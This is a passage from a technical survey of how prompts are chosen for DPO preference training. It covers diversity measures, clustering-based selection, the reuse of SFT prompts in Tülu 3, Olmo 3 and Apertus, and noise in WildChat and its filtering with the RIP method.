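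The measure's usefulness depends on how $L$ represents the examples. Wang and colleagues tried embeddings from two language models and also the gradient that each example produces during training. Across nine SFT datasets, only the gradient version predicted how well the trained models followed instructions, with a correlation of −0.85. But that gradient depends on the response as well as the prompt, and the datasets differed in both. To the researchers' surprise, preference datasets scored as more diverse overall than SFT datasets on the same measure, and this held for UltraFeedback even though many of its prompts come from SFT datasets. For preference data, they computed the gradient from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses, so the extra diversity may well come from the responses.

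Other measures compare a selected subset $A$ with the pool $V$ that it came from. *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) uses the facility location function, which finds the most similar selected prompt for every prompt in the pool and adds up the similarities:

$$d(A) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{a \in A} \text{sim}(a, v)$$

Because every pool prompt counts equally, common topics dominate the total. Selecting a prompt that raises the best similarity of 800 Python prompts by 0.01 each adds 8 to the score, while selecting one that raises it by 0.15 for each of 50 poetry prompts adds only 7.5. *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (2024) chooses prompts for annotation with the k-center objective, which minimizes the largest distance between any pool prompt and its nearest selected prompt. This objective favors outliers instead,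 so a single garbled prompt far from all the others can be selected. Neither function can show that a subject is missing from the whole pool.

### The n-gram formula

Song and colleagues, whose comparison of prompts with responses appeared in the previous section, measure diversity from the words themselves. Their formula multiplies a measure of repetition by a power of the number of prompts $m$:

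$$d = r_{\text{unique}} \times m^p$$

Here $r_{\text{unique}}$ is the number of distinct n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive tokens) divided by the total number of n-grams. Song and colleagues use runs of two tokens and set $p$ to 0.5. If each word is a token, the prompts "Write a poem" and "Write a song" contain four such runs, three of them distinct, so $d$ is 0.75 × √2, or about 1.06.

They trained models on subsets of 1,500 to 36,000 prompts and found a roughly linear relation between $d$ and the average reward score. They report the mean squared error of the fitted line but no correlation coefficient. For OPT-1.3B trained with PRO, the error was 0.000028, compared with 0.00012 for a line based on the number of prompts alone. With SFT, the error for the line based on $d$ was 0.0000088.

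This is weak evidence for the value of variety, because the larger subsets also had the higher diversity scores. Rewards rose quickly at first and then levelled off, much as a square root does, so $\sqrt{m}$ alone might fit nearly as well. Song and colleagues did not report that comparison. They also suggest choosing the $p$ that gives the best fit, which would make a good fit less informative.

A second experiment held the number of prompts at 12,000. The researchers started with 6,000 prompts and added 6,000 that shared few two-token runs with the existing ones. The resulting set had a $d$ of 19.75, compared with 18.86 for 12,000 random prompts, so about 18% of its runs were distinct rather than 17%. Scores improved in five of six comparisons, with changes between −0.44 and +0.87 points. Song and colleagues call the gains slight and think the exceptions may be normal fluctuation. The difference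 in diversity was also small, so selecting more strongly for diversity might have a larger effect.

The formula does not account for meaning. "How do I boil an egg?" and "What's the best way to cook eggs in water?" share no two-word sequence, so they count as entirely different. Typos and random strings of characters also raise the score.

### Selection by clustering

A developer who wants a varied subset can build the variety in directly. A common procedure has four steps:

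1. Compute an embedding of every prompt.
2. Group the embeddings into clusters. The usual algorithm, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centers and assigns each prompt to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average of its prompts and repeats until the groups settle.
3. Set a quota for each cluster.
4. Draw prompts at random within each cluster until the quota is full.

The quota for each cluster matters most. Suppose the developer wants 90 of the 1,000 prompts, and the clusters match the three subjects. A simple random draw gives an average of about 72 Python prompts, 14 health prompts and 4 poetry prompts, though the number of poetry prompts typically varies between about two and seven. Equal quotas give 30 of each, so a poetry prompt has a 60% chance of selection, 16 times the 3.75% chance for a Python prompt. With one pair per prompt, poetry's share of the terms in the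 DPO loss rises from about 5% to a third.

That is useful if the model is bad at poetry or if the pool underrepresents what users want. But equal quotas increase the share of any rare kind of prompt. Suppose the 50 prompts in the smallest cluster were instead fragments of text that users pasted by accident. A random draw would include four or five of them, but equal quotas would include 30, so a third of the training pairs would compare guesses at what the user meant. Equal quotas are particularly likely to increase the share of junk because it often resembles nothing else in the pool and so ends up in small clusters of its own. Developers can reduce the problem by filtering out poor prompts before setting the quotas.

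They can also cap large clusters instead of making all clusters equal. *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this for SFT, cutting large clusters down to a set size before sampling. On one dataset of programming tasks, this kept 79% of the data. In the example, a cap of 150 would leave clusters of 150, 150 and 50, and a random draw of 90 from these would contain about 39, 39 and 13.

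The effect of equal quotas also depends on how the prompts are clustered. If k-means divided the same 1,000 prompts into 20 clusters of 50, Python would have 16 clusters, health three and poetry one. Equal quotas would then select an average of 72 Python prompts, 13.5 health prompts and 4.5 poetry prompts, the same as random sampling.

### Results from supervised fine-tuning

Most experiments with diverse selection concern SFT. Lu and colleagues used tags to choose 6,000 diverse and complex examples, and models trained on these did better on a chat benchmark than models trained on much larger datasets. Since they also selected for complexity, the improvement may not be due to diversity alone.

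Wang and colleagues compared diverse selection with random selection, using each method to draw 10,000 examples from each of two datasets of 50,000. On Alpaca, a fairly repetitive synthetic dataset, random selection led to an AlpacaEval win rate of 18%, compared with 26% for diverse selection based on gradients and 20% for diverse selection based on prompt embeddings. On the more varied UltraChat, random selection reached 57% and both diverse methods reached 58%. The researchers suggest that random selection after basic deduplication may be enough when the data is already diverse. Choosing the examples with the longest responses did better than any of these methods, with 39% on Alpaca and 64% on UltraChat, although this early version of AlpacaEval did not correct for the judge's preference for length.

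Diversity can also correct the bias of another selection rule. *Data-DPO* (2026), despite its name, selects SFT data for models that process images and text. Choosing examples only by a learned score of what the model prefers gave 92.3 points, compared with 95.3 for random selection, because the chosen examples clustered in a narrow, easy region. Adding a diversity term raised the result to 99.3.

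These findings may not carry over to DPO. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues that many selection methods designed for SFT are unsuitable or suboptimal for preference data because it is structured differently. Varied prompts do not guarantee varied comparisons between responses. For example, the better responses to a question about tax and a question about gardening may both be better only because they are more detailed, while the response pairs for two similar Python questions may contain quite different mistakes.

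### Tests on preference data

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few direct tests of prompt diversity in DPO, as a baseline for the filter they propose in *R.I.P*. They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 20,000 unique prompts from WildChat. The model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form a pair.

To select for diversity, they tagged the prompts with the public InsTag model and went through them one at a time, discarding a prompt if the selected set already covered all its tags. In the version they tested on benchmarks, they allowed up to three prompts per tag and ignored tags that appeared only a few times in WildChat, because they had noticed that rare tags such as "serve size" and "market failure" might not be real categories. The resulting set had 9,952 prompts.

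| Training prompts | Number | AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| Full set | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Selected for tag diversity | 9,952 | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.4 |
| Random sample of prompts with at least two tags | 10,000 | 46.3 | 39.0 | 42.4 |

The diverse selection did much worse than the full set on AlpacaEval 2 and somewhat better on Arena-Hard and WildBench. The length correction did not cause the drop on AlpacaEval 2, because the uncorrected win rate also fell, from 45.9 to 41.1. The gain on Arena-Hard is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (35.9 to 40.1 for the full set and 38.0 to 43.2 for the diverse one). On WildBench, scores rose in four of the five task categories and fell slightly for requests for information.

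The selection also halved the number of prompts, so diversity can't account for all of these differences. The last row of the table helps to separate the effect of diversity from that of using fewer prompts. Yu and colleagues included it to test complexity, but excluding prompts with only one tag is a fairly mild filter, so this row is the closest thing to a random half that they tested on the benchmarks. It shows the same pattern, but weaker. The diverse selection scored only 1.4 points higher than this row on Arena-Hard and 1.0 higher on WildBench, and it scored 6.2 lower on AlpacaEval 2. A good part of the gains may therefore have come from using fewer prompts, while the loss on AlpacaEval 2 seems to come mostly from the selection itself.

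Their preliminary tests did include a true random sample of 10,000 prompts. In these tests, they scored models with a reward model on 470 validation prompts. The model trained on the random sample scored 0.1820. Models trained on ten versions of the diversity filter, each also cut to 10,000 prompts, scored between 0.1797 and 0.1831, and eight scored below the random sample. The version in the table was the best of the ten, so its small lead may be luck. The experiment gives little reason to prefer tag diversity to random sampling.

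Clustering did better in *DOG-DPO*, a study of safety training by Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026). They pooled about 259,000 preference pairs from five safety datasets and trained models with DPO on equal-sized subsets, some chosen at random and some by k-means. The table shows robustness, which is one minus the average success rate of attacks designed to make the model produce harmful content.

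| Model | Pairs | Random | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 10,000 | 0.679 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30,000 | 0.692 | 0.749 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10,000 | 0.810 | 0.907 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30,000 | 0.811 | 0.898 |

K-means performed better in every comparison, and the models' average scores on a truthfulness and a toxicity benchmark also rose. At 30,000 pairs, the models refused harmless requests about as often as those trained on random pairs, so greater caution does not explain the gain. But on Llama 3.1 8B, where Zhang and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, random selection was better on three of four safety tests.

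The pool may also have favored clustering. One dataset supplied about half of the pairs, while Egida, which is used to train models to resist attacks like those in the tests, supplied only 2.5%. If k-means selected more pairs from Egida, the gain could come from a closer match to the tests. The study is also more about pairs than prompts. It is unclear from the description whether k-means grouped prompts or whole pairs, and the study's own method ignores prompt similarity. That method represents each pair by the difference between the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, then selects pairs whose differences point in varied directions. With 10,000 pairs, it raised the 3B model's robustness to 0.956. A version without the diversity term reached 0.908, about the same as k-means. With 30,000 pairs, the diversity term made almost no difference (0.966 against 0.961),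 perhaps because a larger subset covers most of the directions anyway.

Random sampling was also hard to improve on in the general-purpose Olmo 3 recipe. Ettinger and colleagues began with a nearly uniform random sample of 100,000 prompts, with WildChat limited to 35% of the mix. They found this to be a strong baseline, then varied the share of each subject. Adding more programming prompts made the model worse on programming benchmarks. Their explanation is that the share of prompts on a subject does not reliably match the contrast between the responses, so adding prompts on a subject does not necessarily improve training on it.

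## New prompts versus prompts already used in supervised fine-tuning

A recipe on the scale of Tülu 3 needs hundreds of thousands of prompts for DPO, and a developer who has just finished SFT already has more than that. Reusing these prompts saves the work of finding, filtering and checking new ones. The responses can still be new, as they were for most of the reused prompts in Tülu 3. However, a model may gain less from comparisons on a prompt that SFT has already trained it to answer.

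### What SFT changes before DPO begins

The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 teams made two passes over their SFT data, so their models trained on each prompt and its answer twice. SFT on answer A to a prompt might, for example, change a model's probabilities of giving answers A, B and C from 40%, 30% and 30% to 80%, 10% and 10%. Real responses are much longer and each one is far less probable, but probability can shift in the same way between groups of similar responses.

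After SFT, the model's samples are less varied. The chance that two of its responses are the same has risen from 34% to 66%. Identical responses cannot form a preference pair, and similar ones give the judge little to compare. This affects only on-policy responses, because the other models in the pool did not go through the same SFT.

The reference probabilities change too. DPO measures change from the SFT model, so a preference the model already learned in SFT does not reduce a pair's initial weight. If the judge chooses A over B and the SFT model already favors A by eight to one, the pair starts with the same weight as one on which the model is undecided.

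SFT reduces how far the probability of the chosen response can still rise. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the log-ratio of a response $y$ cannot exceed $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. For answer A, SFT lowers this limit from 0.92 to 0.22, so most of any further increase in the margin has to come from making the rejected response less probable. The limit matters mainly for short answers. A 200-token response with a typical token probability of 0.7 has a limit of about 71, and if SFT raises that probability to 0.8, the limit is still about 45.

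Updates on familiar tokens are also smaller. A language model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If SFT raises a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, this gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

The argument above assumes that the chosen response resembles the SFT answer. If the judge prefers B to A, reuse has the opposite effect. SFT lowered B's probability from 30% to 10%, so its log-ratio can rise by up to 2.30 instead of 1.20, and DPO has to undo part of what SFT did. Such pairs could be common when the SFT answers come from an older model and the chosen responses from a newer one. It is therefore unclear from theory alone whether reuse leaves the model with less to learn or more.

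The limits and gradients follow from the formulas. The idea that reused prompts produce less varied samples, and so weaker preference pairs, is plausible but untested in DPO. Lambert and colleagues compared reused and unused prompts directly, but they reported benchmark scores, not the variety of the samples or the reward gaps. Research on reasoning models offers only a loose analogy. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research, citing one study in which SFT restricted what a model later explored in reinforcement learning and another in which stronger SFT gave reinforcement learning a better start.

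### How much of a trace does one example leave?

SFT also changes how a model answers prompts outside the SFT data. After training on thousands of recipe requests, a model will probably answer a new recipe request in much the same style. The effect of reusing an SFT prompt in DPO is therefore only the difference between using that prompt and using a similar one outside the SFT data.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured that difference indirectly in *OLMo-Detect*. They tested how well various methods can tell whether a text was in the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They matched the training texts with unseen texts that used similar vocabulary, and rejected any unseen text that shared 20% or more of its 13-token sequences with the training data. For the smallest model, the post-training part of the test used 225 training texts and 225 unseen texts for SFT, 113 of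 each for DPO, and 290 of each for reinforcement learning.

One of the simplest ways to detect training texts is to measure perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to the model. Texts from the training data should have lower perplexity. On the post-training texts, this method had an average AUC of 0.66 across four model sizes. The AUC here is the chance that a random training text has lower perplexity than a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

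Individual examples thus leave only a faint trace. However, the figure pools all three post-training stages, and curated math problems were much easier to detect than other kinds of text. It also concerns the probability of a given text, so a model's samples could still have become noticeably less varied on the prompts it trained on. Even so, a weak trace suggests only a small difference between reused and unused prompts from the same source.

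### Reasons to reuse prompts

A model can usually give a competent answer to a prompt from its SFT data. That may make its own responses more useful for DPO, because a judge can compare a decent answer with a better one. On an unfamiliar request, all the samples may be poor, so the chosen response is only the least bad of them. This argument is untested for reused prompts specifically.

Rafailov and colleagues recommend that developers who have preference data but no SFT model first train on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference model. Every DPO prompt is then a reused prompt, and the SFT answer is the chosen response itself, which leaves the model the least room to raise its probability further. They recommend this because DPO works best when the reference model resembles the source of the responses, and imitating the chosen ones brings it closer. The advice is meant for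 developers without an SFT model and doesn't show that reused prompts are better than new ones.

A preference pair can also teach something that SFT cannot, because it includes a worse response. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on responses from Qwen 3 32B made their Olmo 3 reasoning model worse, but pairing responses from the same model with much weaker ones produced useful DPO data.

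Part of the Tülu 3 data is a more direct example. Lambert and colleagues took prompts with explicit constraints from an SFT dataset and kept the original answers as the chosen responses. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one constraint, and a response to the new version, which would break the original instructions, became the rejected response. Adding nearly 20,000 of these pairs to a mixture of reused prompts raised the IFEval score from 72.1 to 79.1, while the average over all benchmarks rose only from 60.5 to 60.8. The pairs therefore produced a large gain on the skill they targeted, even though they reused both the prompts and their SFT answers. The experiment had no matching set of new prompts, so it doesn't show whether new ones would have worked better.

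### Tülu 3's direct comparison

Lambert and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts already used in SFT and compared them with prompts they had left out of the SFT mixture. The unused prompts came from the same open datasets, including WildChat, OpenAssistant (conversations written by volunteers), Aya (multilingual instructions) and SciRIFF (tasks based on scientific papers). DPO on the unused prompts led to slightly better performance. The team concluded that new prompts can help, but judged from its best mixture that combining reused and unused prompts works best.

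This is the most relevant experiment on the question, and taking both sets of prompts from the same datasets removes the most obvious confounder. If the unused prompts had come from UltraFeedback, for example, any advantage might have been due to the kinds of request in UltraFeedback. But the two sets may still contain different proportions of math, code and conversation, because a dataset has no unused prompts left if SFT used them all. The advantage was also small enough that ordinary variation between training runs could explain it.

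A developer could compare new and used prompts more cleanly by randomly splitting one pool of prompts into halves, training an SFT model on the first half, and then running DPO separately on each half with responses from the same models. Repeating the experiment with the halves swapped would cancel any remaining difference between them. On-policy responses would need a separate test, because less varied samples should matter most there. Lambert and colleagues found that including responses from the SFT model improved DPO, but all the prompts in that test came from the SFT mixture, so the result does not show whether the benefit is larger on unused prompts.

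### The WildChat result and the final mixtures

A second experiment, however, seems to support reusing prompts. When Lambert and colleagues added WildChat prompts to the preference data, the prompts already used in supervised fine-tuning gave a higher average score alone than when combined with unused ones.

The two results are compatible, because the WildChat experiment changed much more than the share of reused prompts. The final mixtures draw on 17,207 reused WildChat prompts and 82,783 unused ones. If the experiment used similar amounts, adding the unused prompts increased the WildChat portion almost sixfold. In the final mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model, the same addition would have raised WildChat's share of the pairs from about 10% to 31%. Scores may have fallen because the mixture contained too much casual conversation, or because the larger dataset meant more updates. A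 test of reuse alone would have replaced some of the reused prompts with the same number of unused ones.

The table shows what the final mixtures contain. The constraints are of the type that IFEval checks.

| Prompts | Relation to the SFT data | Pairs | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT prompts with off-policy responses | Reused | 96,911 | Yes | Yes |
| SFT prompts with one on-policy response | Reused | 19,444 | Yes | Yes |
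| WildChat, reused | Reused | 17,207 | Yes | Yes |
| WildChat, unused | Unused, same source | 82,783 | No | Yes |
| UltraFeedback | Separate source | 41,635 | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts from the older Tülu 2 SFT data, with added constraints | Altered | 65,530 | Yes | Yes |
| WildChat prompts that contain constraints | Not stated | 10,792 | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic prompts with constraints | Taken from SFT data | 19,890 | Yes | No |

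Prompts labelled as reused supply 49% of the pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 40% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Including the synthetic prompts with constraints raises the smaller model's share to about 57%. The mixtures therefore support the team's view that a combination works, though it differs between the two models. The smaller model's mixture has no set of prompts labelled as unused, while unused WildChat prompts make up a quarter of the larger model's pairs. The smaller model's new material comes mostly from UltraFeedback and from constraints added to older prompts.

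It is unclear why the larger model benefited from these prompts when the smaller one did not. The team ran most of its mixture experiments on the smaller model, and chose each final mixture for its average score and its results on particular skills. The training settings may have played a part. Using the 70-billion-parameter model, Lambert and colleagues compared their eventual best mixture with one that had no general WildChat prompts. The best mixture led by 74.35 to 71.17 at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, but trailed by 71.14 to 72.74 at 5 × 10⁻⁷. The two mixtures differed in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of unused prompts. It does show that which mixture scores higher can depend on the learning rate, and the team trained the final smaller model at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the larger one at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

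### Olmo 3 mostly draws on its SFT data

A year later, Ettinger and colleagues used few new prompts for DPO of the Olmo 3 models without explicit reasoning. Their table of prompt sources lists 259,922 DPO prompts for these models, of which 23,181 (9%) appear under the heading "Not used in SFT": 22,303 from UltraFeedback and 878 from DaringAnteater, a collection of synthetic instructions.

The model had not necessarily trained on all of the other 91%, because three more rows have no SFT count. One contains 6,667 synthetic prompts with constraints, and the other two contain 10,000 conversations with several turns. Including these rows raises the share without an SFT count to 15%. Language models made the conversations by extending prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data, either adding follow-up requests or inserting related questions before the original prompt. The conversations are therefore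 hard to classify, since the model may have trained on one message but not on the whole conversation.

The SciRIFF row is even odder, with 8,874 prompts for DPO but only 4,557 for SFT. If all the DPO prompts were different, at least 4,317 of them would be new. But Xu and colleagues, who later used the same dataset, found that it repeats a minority of its prompts. Since 8,874 is slightly less than twice 4,557, most SciRIFF prompts may appear twice, perhaps once with responses from a large and a tiny model and once with responses that a judge ranked. Or the team may have returned to the original SciRIFF data for more prompts.

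The label "Not used in SFT" also applies to whole datasets rather than individual prompts. UltraFeedback includes prompts from FLAN, and the SFT data contains 89,981 FLAN prompts, so some of UltraFeedback's prompts may be copies or near-duplicates of prompts in the SFT data. Because the institute released both datasets, anyone could match the prompts to measure how many were reused.

For the reasoning models, the equivalent table lists 33,867 of 200,000 prompts (17%) as not used in SFT. The label is even less informative here, because the other prompts came from the SFT data for the models without explicit reasoning, and the reasoning models had their own SFT dataset.

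Whatever the exact rate, DPO produced large gains despite heavy reuse of prompts. In the 7-billion-parameter model without explicit reasoning, it raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 65.1 to 79.6. The length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 21.8 to 43.3, and the score on BigBench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 51.0 to 69.3. Scores on two of the three coding benchmarks fell slightly. The team doesn't report results for an equally large set of unused prompts.

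One experiment by Ettinger and colleagues gives some evidence for unused prompts. They removed one group of prompts at a time from a mixture of 100,000. Removing the group labelled "misc/SFT unused" lowered the average over nine benchmarks the most, from 54.3 to 48.3, which is below the 50.1 that the model scored before DPO. More than half of the total loss came from a single coding benchmark, HumanEval, where the score fell from 68.5 to 38.6. HumanEval scores were erratic throughout these experiments, falling to 51.0 when the team removed safety prompts and to 51.7 when it added more coding prompts. Without HumanEval, the average drops from 52.5 to 49.5, which is still the largest fall for any group.

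The group mixes unused prompts with miscellaneous ones, so part of the loss may be unrelated to reuse. It also probably contained all the UltraFeedback prompts in the mixture, which cover a wide range of general requests. Removing the prompts about following instructions caused the second-largest fall in the AlpacaEval score, even though most of them came from SFT sources. The experiment suggests that the general prompts were valuable, but it does not show whether it mattered that the model had not trained on them before.

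### The same prompts with a different SFT model

Whether a prompt is reused depends on the model as well as the dataset. Apertus 1.5 is a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, developed mainly by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Xu and colleagues kept the prompts from the Olmo 3 preference dataset and discarded its responses and labels. After removing very long examples and those that overlapped with benchmarks, they had 245,898 prompts left.

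Most of these prompts came from Olmo 3's SFT data, but the Apertus models had gone through a quite different SFT stage, with about 3.7 million text examples. SciRIFF, OpenAssistant and TableGPT (a set of tasks about tables) appear by name in both the SFT and DPO stages, and they supply only 4% of the DPO prompts. The overlap could be larger because the Apertus SFT data also includes 184,580 examples of following constraints, and Xu and colleagues took some of the underlying prompts from Olmo 3's SFT pool. Still, many prompts that count as reused for Olmo 3 are probably new to Apertus.

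Preference training worked for both families. In Apertus, it raised the average score on the main benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one. The two families can't be used to compare reused and new prompts, because their models, responses and benchmarks all differ. The Apertus models had also gone through reinforcement learning before preference training, some of it on prompts from the SFT pool with constraints added.

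### Fresh prompts in repeated rounds

Developers also have to decide whether to reuse prompts when they run DPO more than once. In each round of iterative DPO, the current model writes responses to a set of prompts, a judge ranks them, and DPO on the resulting pairs produces the model for the next round. Developers can use the same prompts in every round or divide the pool so that each round has new ones. If they reuse the prompts, the first round will have moved the model towards the responses that the judge chose, so its new samples may be better but more alike, much as after SFT.

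Good results from using new prompts in each round would not by themselves show that the new prompts helped, because the responses are also new in each round. A fair test would split a pool of prompts in half, run the first round on one half, and then run two versions of the second round, one on the same half and one on the other half. The current model would have to write the responses in both versions.

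The Apertus recipe has evidence on part of this question. Xu and colleagues used two forms of DPO with the same prompts. The offline form trains on a fixed dataset of responses written by 24 other models. In the online form, the current model writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, a judge picks the best and worst, and training updates the model before the next batch. This is like iterative DPO with very short rounds. Training made a single pass over the prompts, so apart from the few repeats in the dataset, each batch contained prompts new to the online stage.

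The 8-billion-parameter model went through the online stage only. The 70-billion-parameter model trained offline first, then online on nearly all the same prompts. The team started with the offline stage because online training alone made this larger model's responses short and brittle, not to test repeated prompts.

An earlier experiment with the smaller model shows how much a second training stage on the same prompts can improve results. The table gives average scores on the main benchmarks and on a separate set the team used to check for overfitting.

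| Training | Main benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 55.4 | 53.5 |

Adding the online stage after the offline one raised the two averages by 1.4 and 2.7 points. The prompts were still useful after a full pass of preference training, at least when paired with new responses. However, the second stage also added more updates, and no version used fresh prompts, which might have done better. For the final 8-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues decided that the small gains from combining the two forms did not justify the extra work.

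New responses may matter more than new prompts. Starting from the same SFT model, offline DPO left the IFEval score almost unchanged (80.2 before, 80.0 after), while online DPO raised it to 86.1. The two runs used nearly identical prompts, so new prompts cannot explain the gap. The runs differed in the source of their responses, but also in their judges and training settings, so the source of the responses may explain only part of the gap.

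## Prompts collected from users, and how poor ones are filtered out

Prompts for DPO come from people or from language models. Prompts collected from users show what they want in their own words, but also include pasted fragments, messages from automated scripts, and requests too vague to interpret without guessing. Developers have to decide which of these to keep.

### Where human prompts come from

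Logs of real chatbot use are the largest source, and Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both use one called WildChat. Its creators put two free chatbots online, one based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, and recorded the conversations. *WildChat* (2024) describes a version that covers April 2023 through April 2024.

Users got free access in exchange for sharing their conversations. They first had to accept an agreement on how the creators would collect, use and share the data. A second window then asked them to agree that their data might be published, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). Before release, the creators used software to remove personal details and replaced each IP address with a code, called a hash, which anyone can still use to link conversations that may come from the same user. *WildFeedback* (2024), a study of user feedback in WildChat, notes that most of the conversations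 have a single turn and that the licence allows reuse with attribution.

These terms attracted atypical users. The chatbots required no account and did not have ChatGPT's usual rate limits, so they suited people who wanted to send many messages. Heavy users dominate WildChat more than they do a random sample of logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. *Trust No Bot* (2024), which examines what people disclose to chatbots, warns that these terms may also have encouraged sensitive or disallowed requests.

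*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily traffic in a later release of 4.8 million conversations. Much of that traffic was not conversation, so the paper used only the data from before September 2024. One of its cleaning steps removed 677,000 conversations from only 3,099 hashed addresses, an average of more than 200 per address.

Researchers can also recruit users and ask for their chat histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people from Prolific, a website for paid study participants, donated theirs from ChatGPT after the researchers explained the risks. Their conversations had more turns and lasted longer than WildChat's. But the study accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so it over-represents committed users too.

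OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote their conversations for a public dataset, so their consent is clearer. But people who volunteer for an open AI project probably have different interests from the general public. They were also writing to help build a dataset rather than because they needed an answer.

In other projects, people contribute ratings more than prompts. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts with two responses each, which human annotators scored for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. According to Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, most of the material came from ShareGPT. People posted conversations there to show them to others, which doesn't mean they agreed to their use in training. About half of HelpSteer2's prompts are requests for information. Careful human ratings of the responses evidently don't guarantee good prompts.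 When Djuhera and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rate the prompts for clarity and specificity, it rated 35% of HelpSteer2's prompts average or worse, compared with less than 25% in each of four other preference datasets.

### How much of WildChat is noise

For their test of tag diversity, Yu and colleagues started with over 250,000 prompts from WildChat. About 70,000 of them used the same template to have the chatbot write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Removing these and the non-English prompts left about 190,000 unique first messages.

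Removing exact copies leaves some templates behind, as Karvonen and colleagues also found. Yu and colleagues describe one group of 646 prompts that all ask for a very short reply to a chat message. Another 804 are scenes written as scripts, such as a conversation in a school literature club, with no instructions. A further 279 are mostly story excerpts, which the user might have wanted the model to continue, summarize or edit.

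To estimate the overall share of poor prompts, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B grade a sample of prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. The instructions defined a useful prompt as one that clearly asks a question, is concise and specific, and stays on topic. Both models gave one of the two worst grades to 22.9% of the prompts. The true share may be higher, because a manual review found that the models sometimes gave better grades to poor prompts. The researchers also had both models answer each prompt three times. They counted a prompt as unsafe if any response was a refusal on safety grounds, which was the case for 12.3% of the prompts.

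Ettinger and colleagues responded to WildChat's quality with a 35% cap in Olmo 3 instead of a filter. The only reason they give for the cap, in a footnote, is "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too."

Noisy prompts can still be useful for training. In the test of tag diversity, DPO on 20,000 unfiltered WildChat prompts more than doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Filtering out the worst of these prompts could improve the results further.

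### Conversational and question-answering prompts

Developers can also choose prompts by type. *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences* (Bernardelle and Demartini, 2024) reported that conversational prompts work better in DPO than question-answering prompts. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three datasets, separately and combined. They used 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each and repeated every run with three random seeds. A judge compared each trained model with the starting model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. They measured improvement as the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

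| Dataset | Type of prompt, as labelled | Training pairs at 100% | Average improvement | Peak improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | Conversational | 6,048 | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| Orca | Question-answering | 10,320 | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Question-answering | 50,880 | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| All three | Both | 67,248 | 15.4 | 19.1 |

The claim holds only when the size of the datasets is taken into account. The conversational dataset peaked nearly as high as the others with far fewer pairs, but UltraFeedback had the highest average of the three. The conversational dataset led Orca by one percentage point on average, but Orca had the higher peak.

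The labels are also doubtful, since nearly a third of UltraFeedback's prompts come from chatbot conversations in ShareGPT. The datasets' responses also come from different models, and a benchmark with two-turn questions may favor training on conversations. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of prompt type.

The combined dataset had only a third more pairs than UltraFeedback, but the average improvement was twice as large. This fits the idea that a mixture of sources helps, although combining the datasets also made the responses more varied.

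### How Rejecting Instruction Preferences works

The obvious way to find poor prompts is to have a model read them. Yu and colleagues instead proposed looking at the responses, in a method they call Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP). They reasoned that an unclear prompt leads to worse responses, and that it also leads to more varied ones, because the model interprets the request differently each time. The method has four steps:

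1. Build pairs as in the test of tag diversity: sample 64 responses to each prompt from the model that DPO will train, and pair the best with the worst according to a reward model (mainly one called ArmoRM).
2. Record the length of the rejected response, its score, and the reward gap between the two responses.
3. Keep the prompt only if the rejected response is longer than the median rejected response and has a higher score than the median, and the reward gap is smaller than the median gap.
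4. Run DPO on the pairs that remain.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the median length was 1,878 (presumably in characters), the median score was 0.126 and the median gap was 0.042. Suppose a user asks how to start a compost heap. The worst of the 64 responses has 2,400 characters and a score of 0.14, and the best has a score of 0.17. The gap is 0.03, so the prompt passes all three tests. Suppose another user pastes a scene from a script without an instruction. The worst response is a 500-character guess with a score of 0.08, and the best has a score of 0.15. The gap is 0.07, so the prompt fails all three tests.

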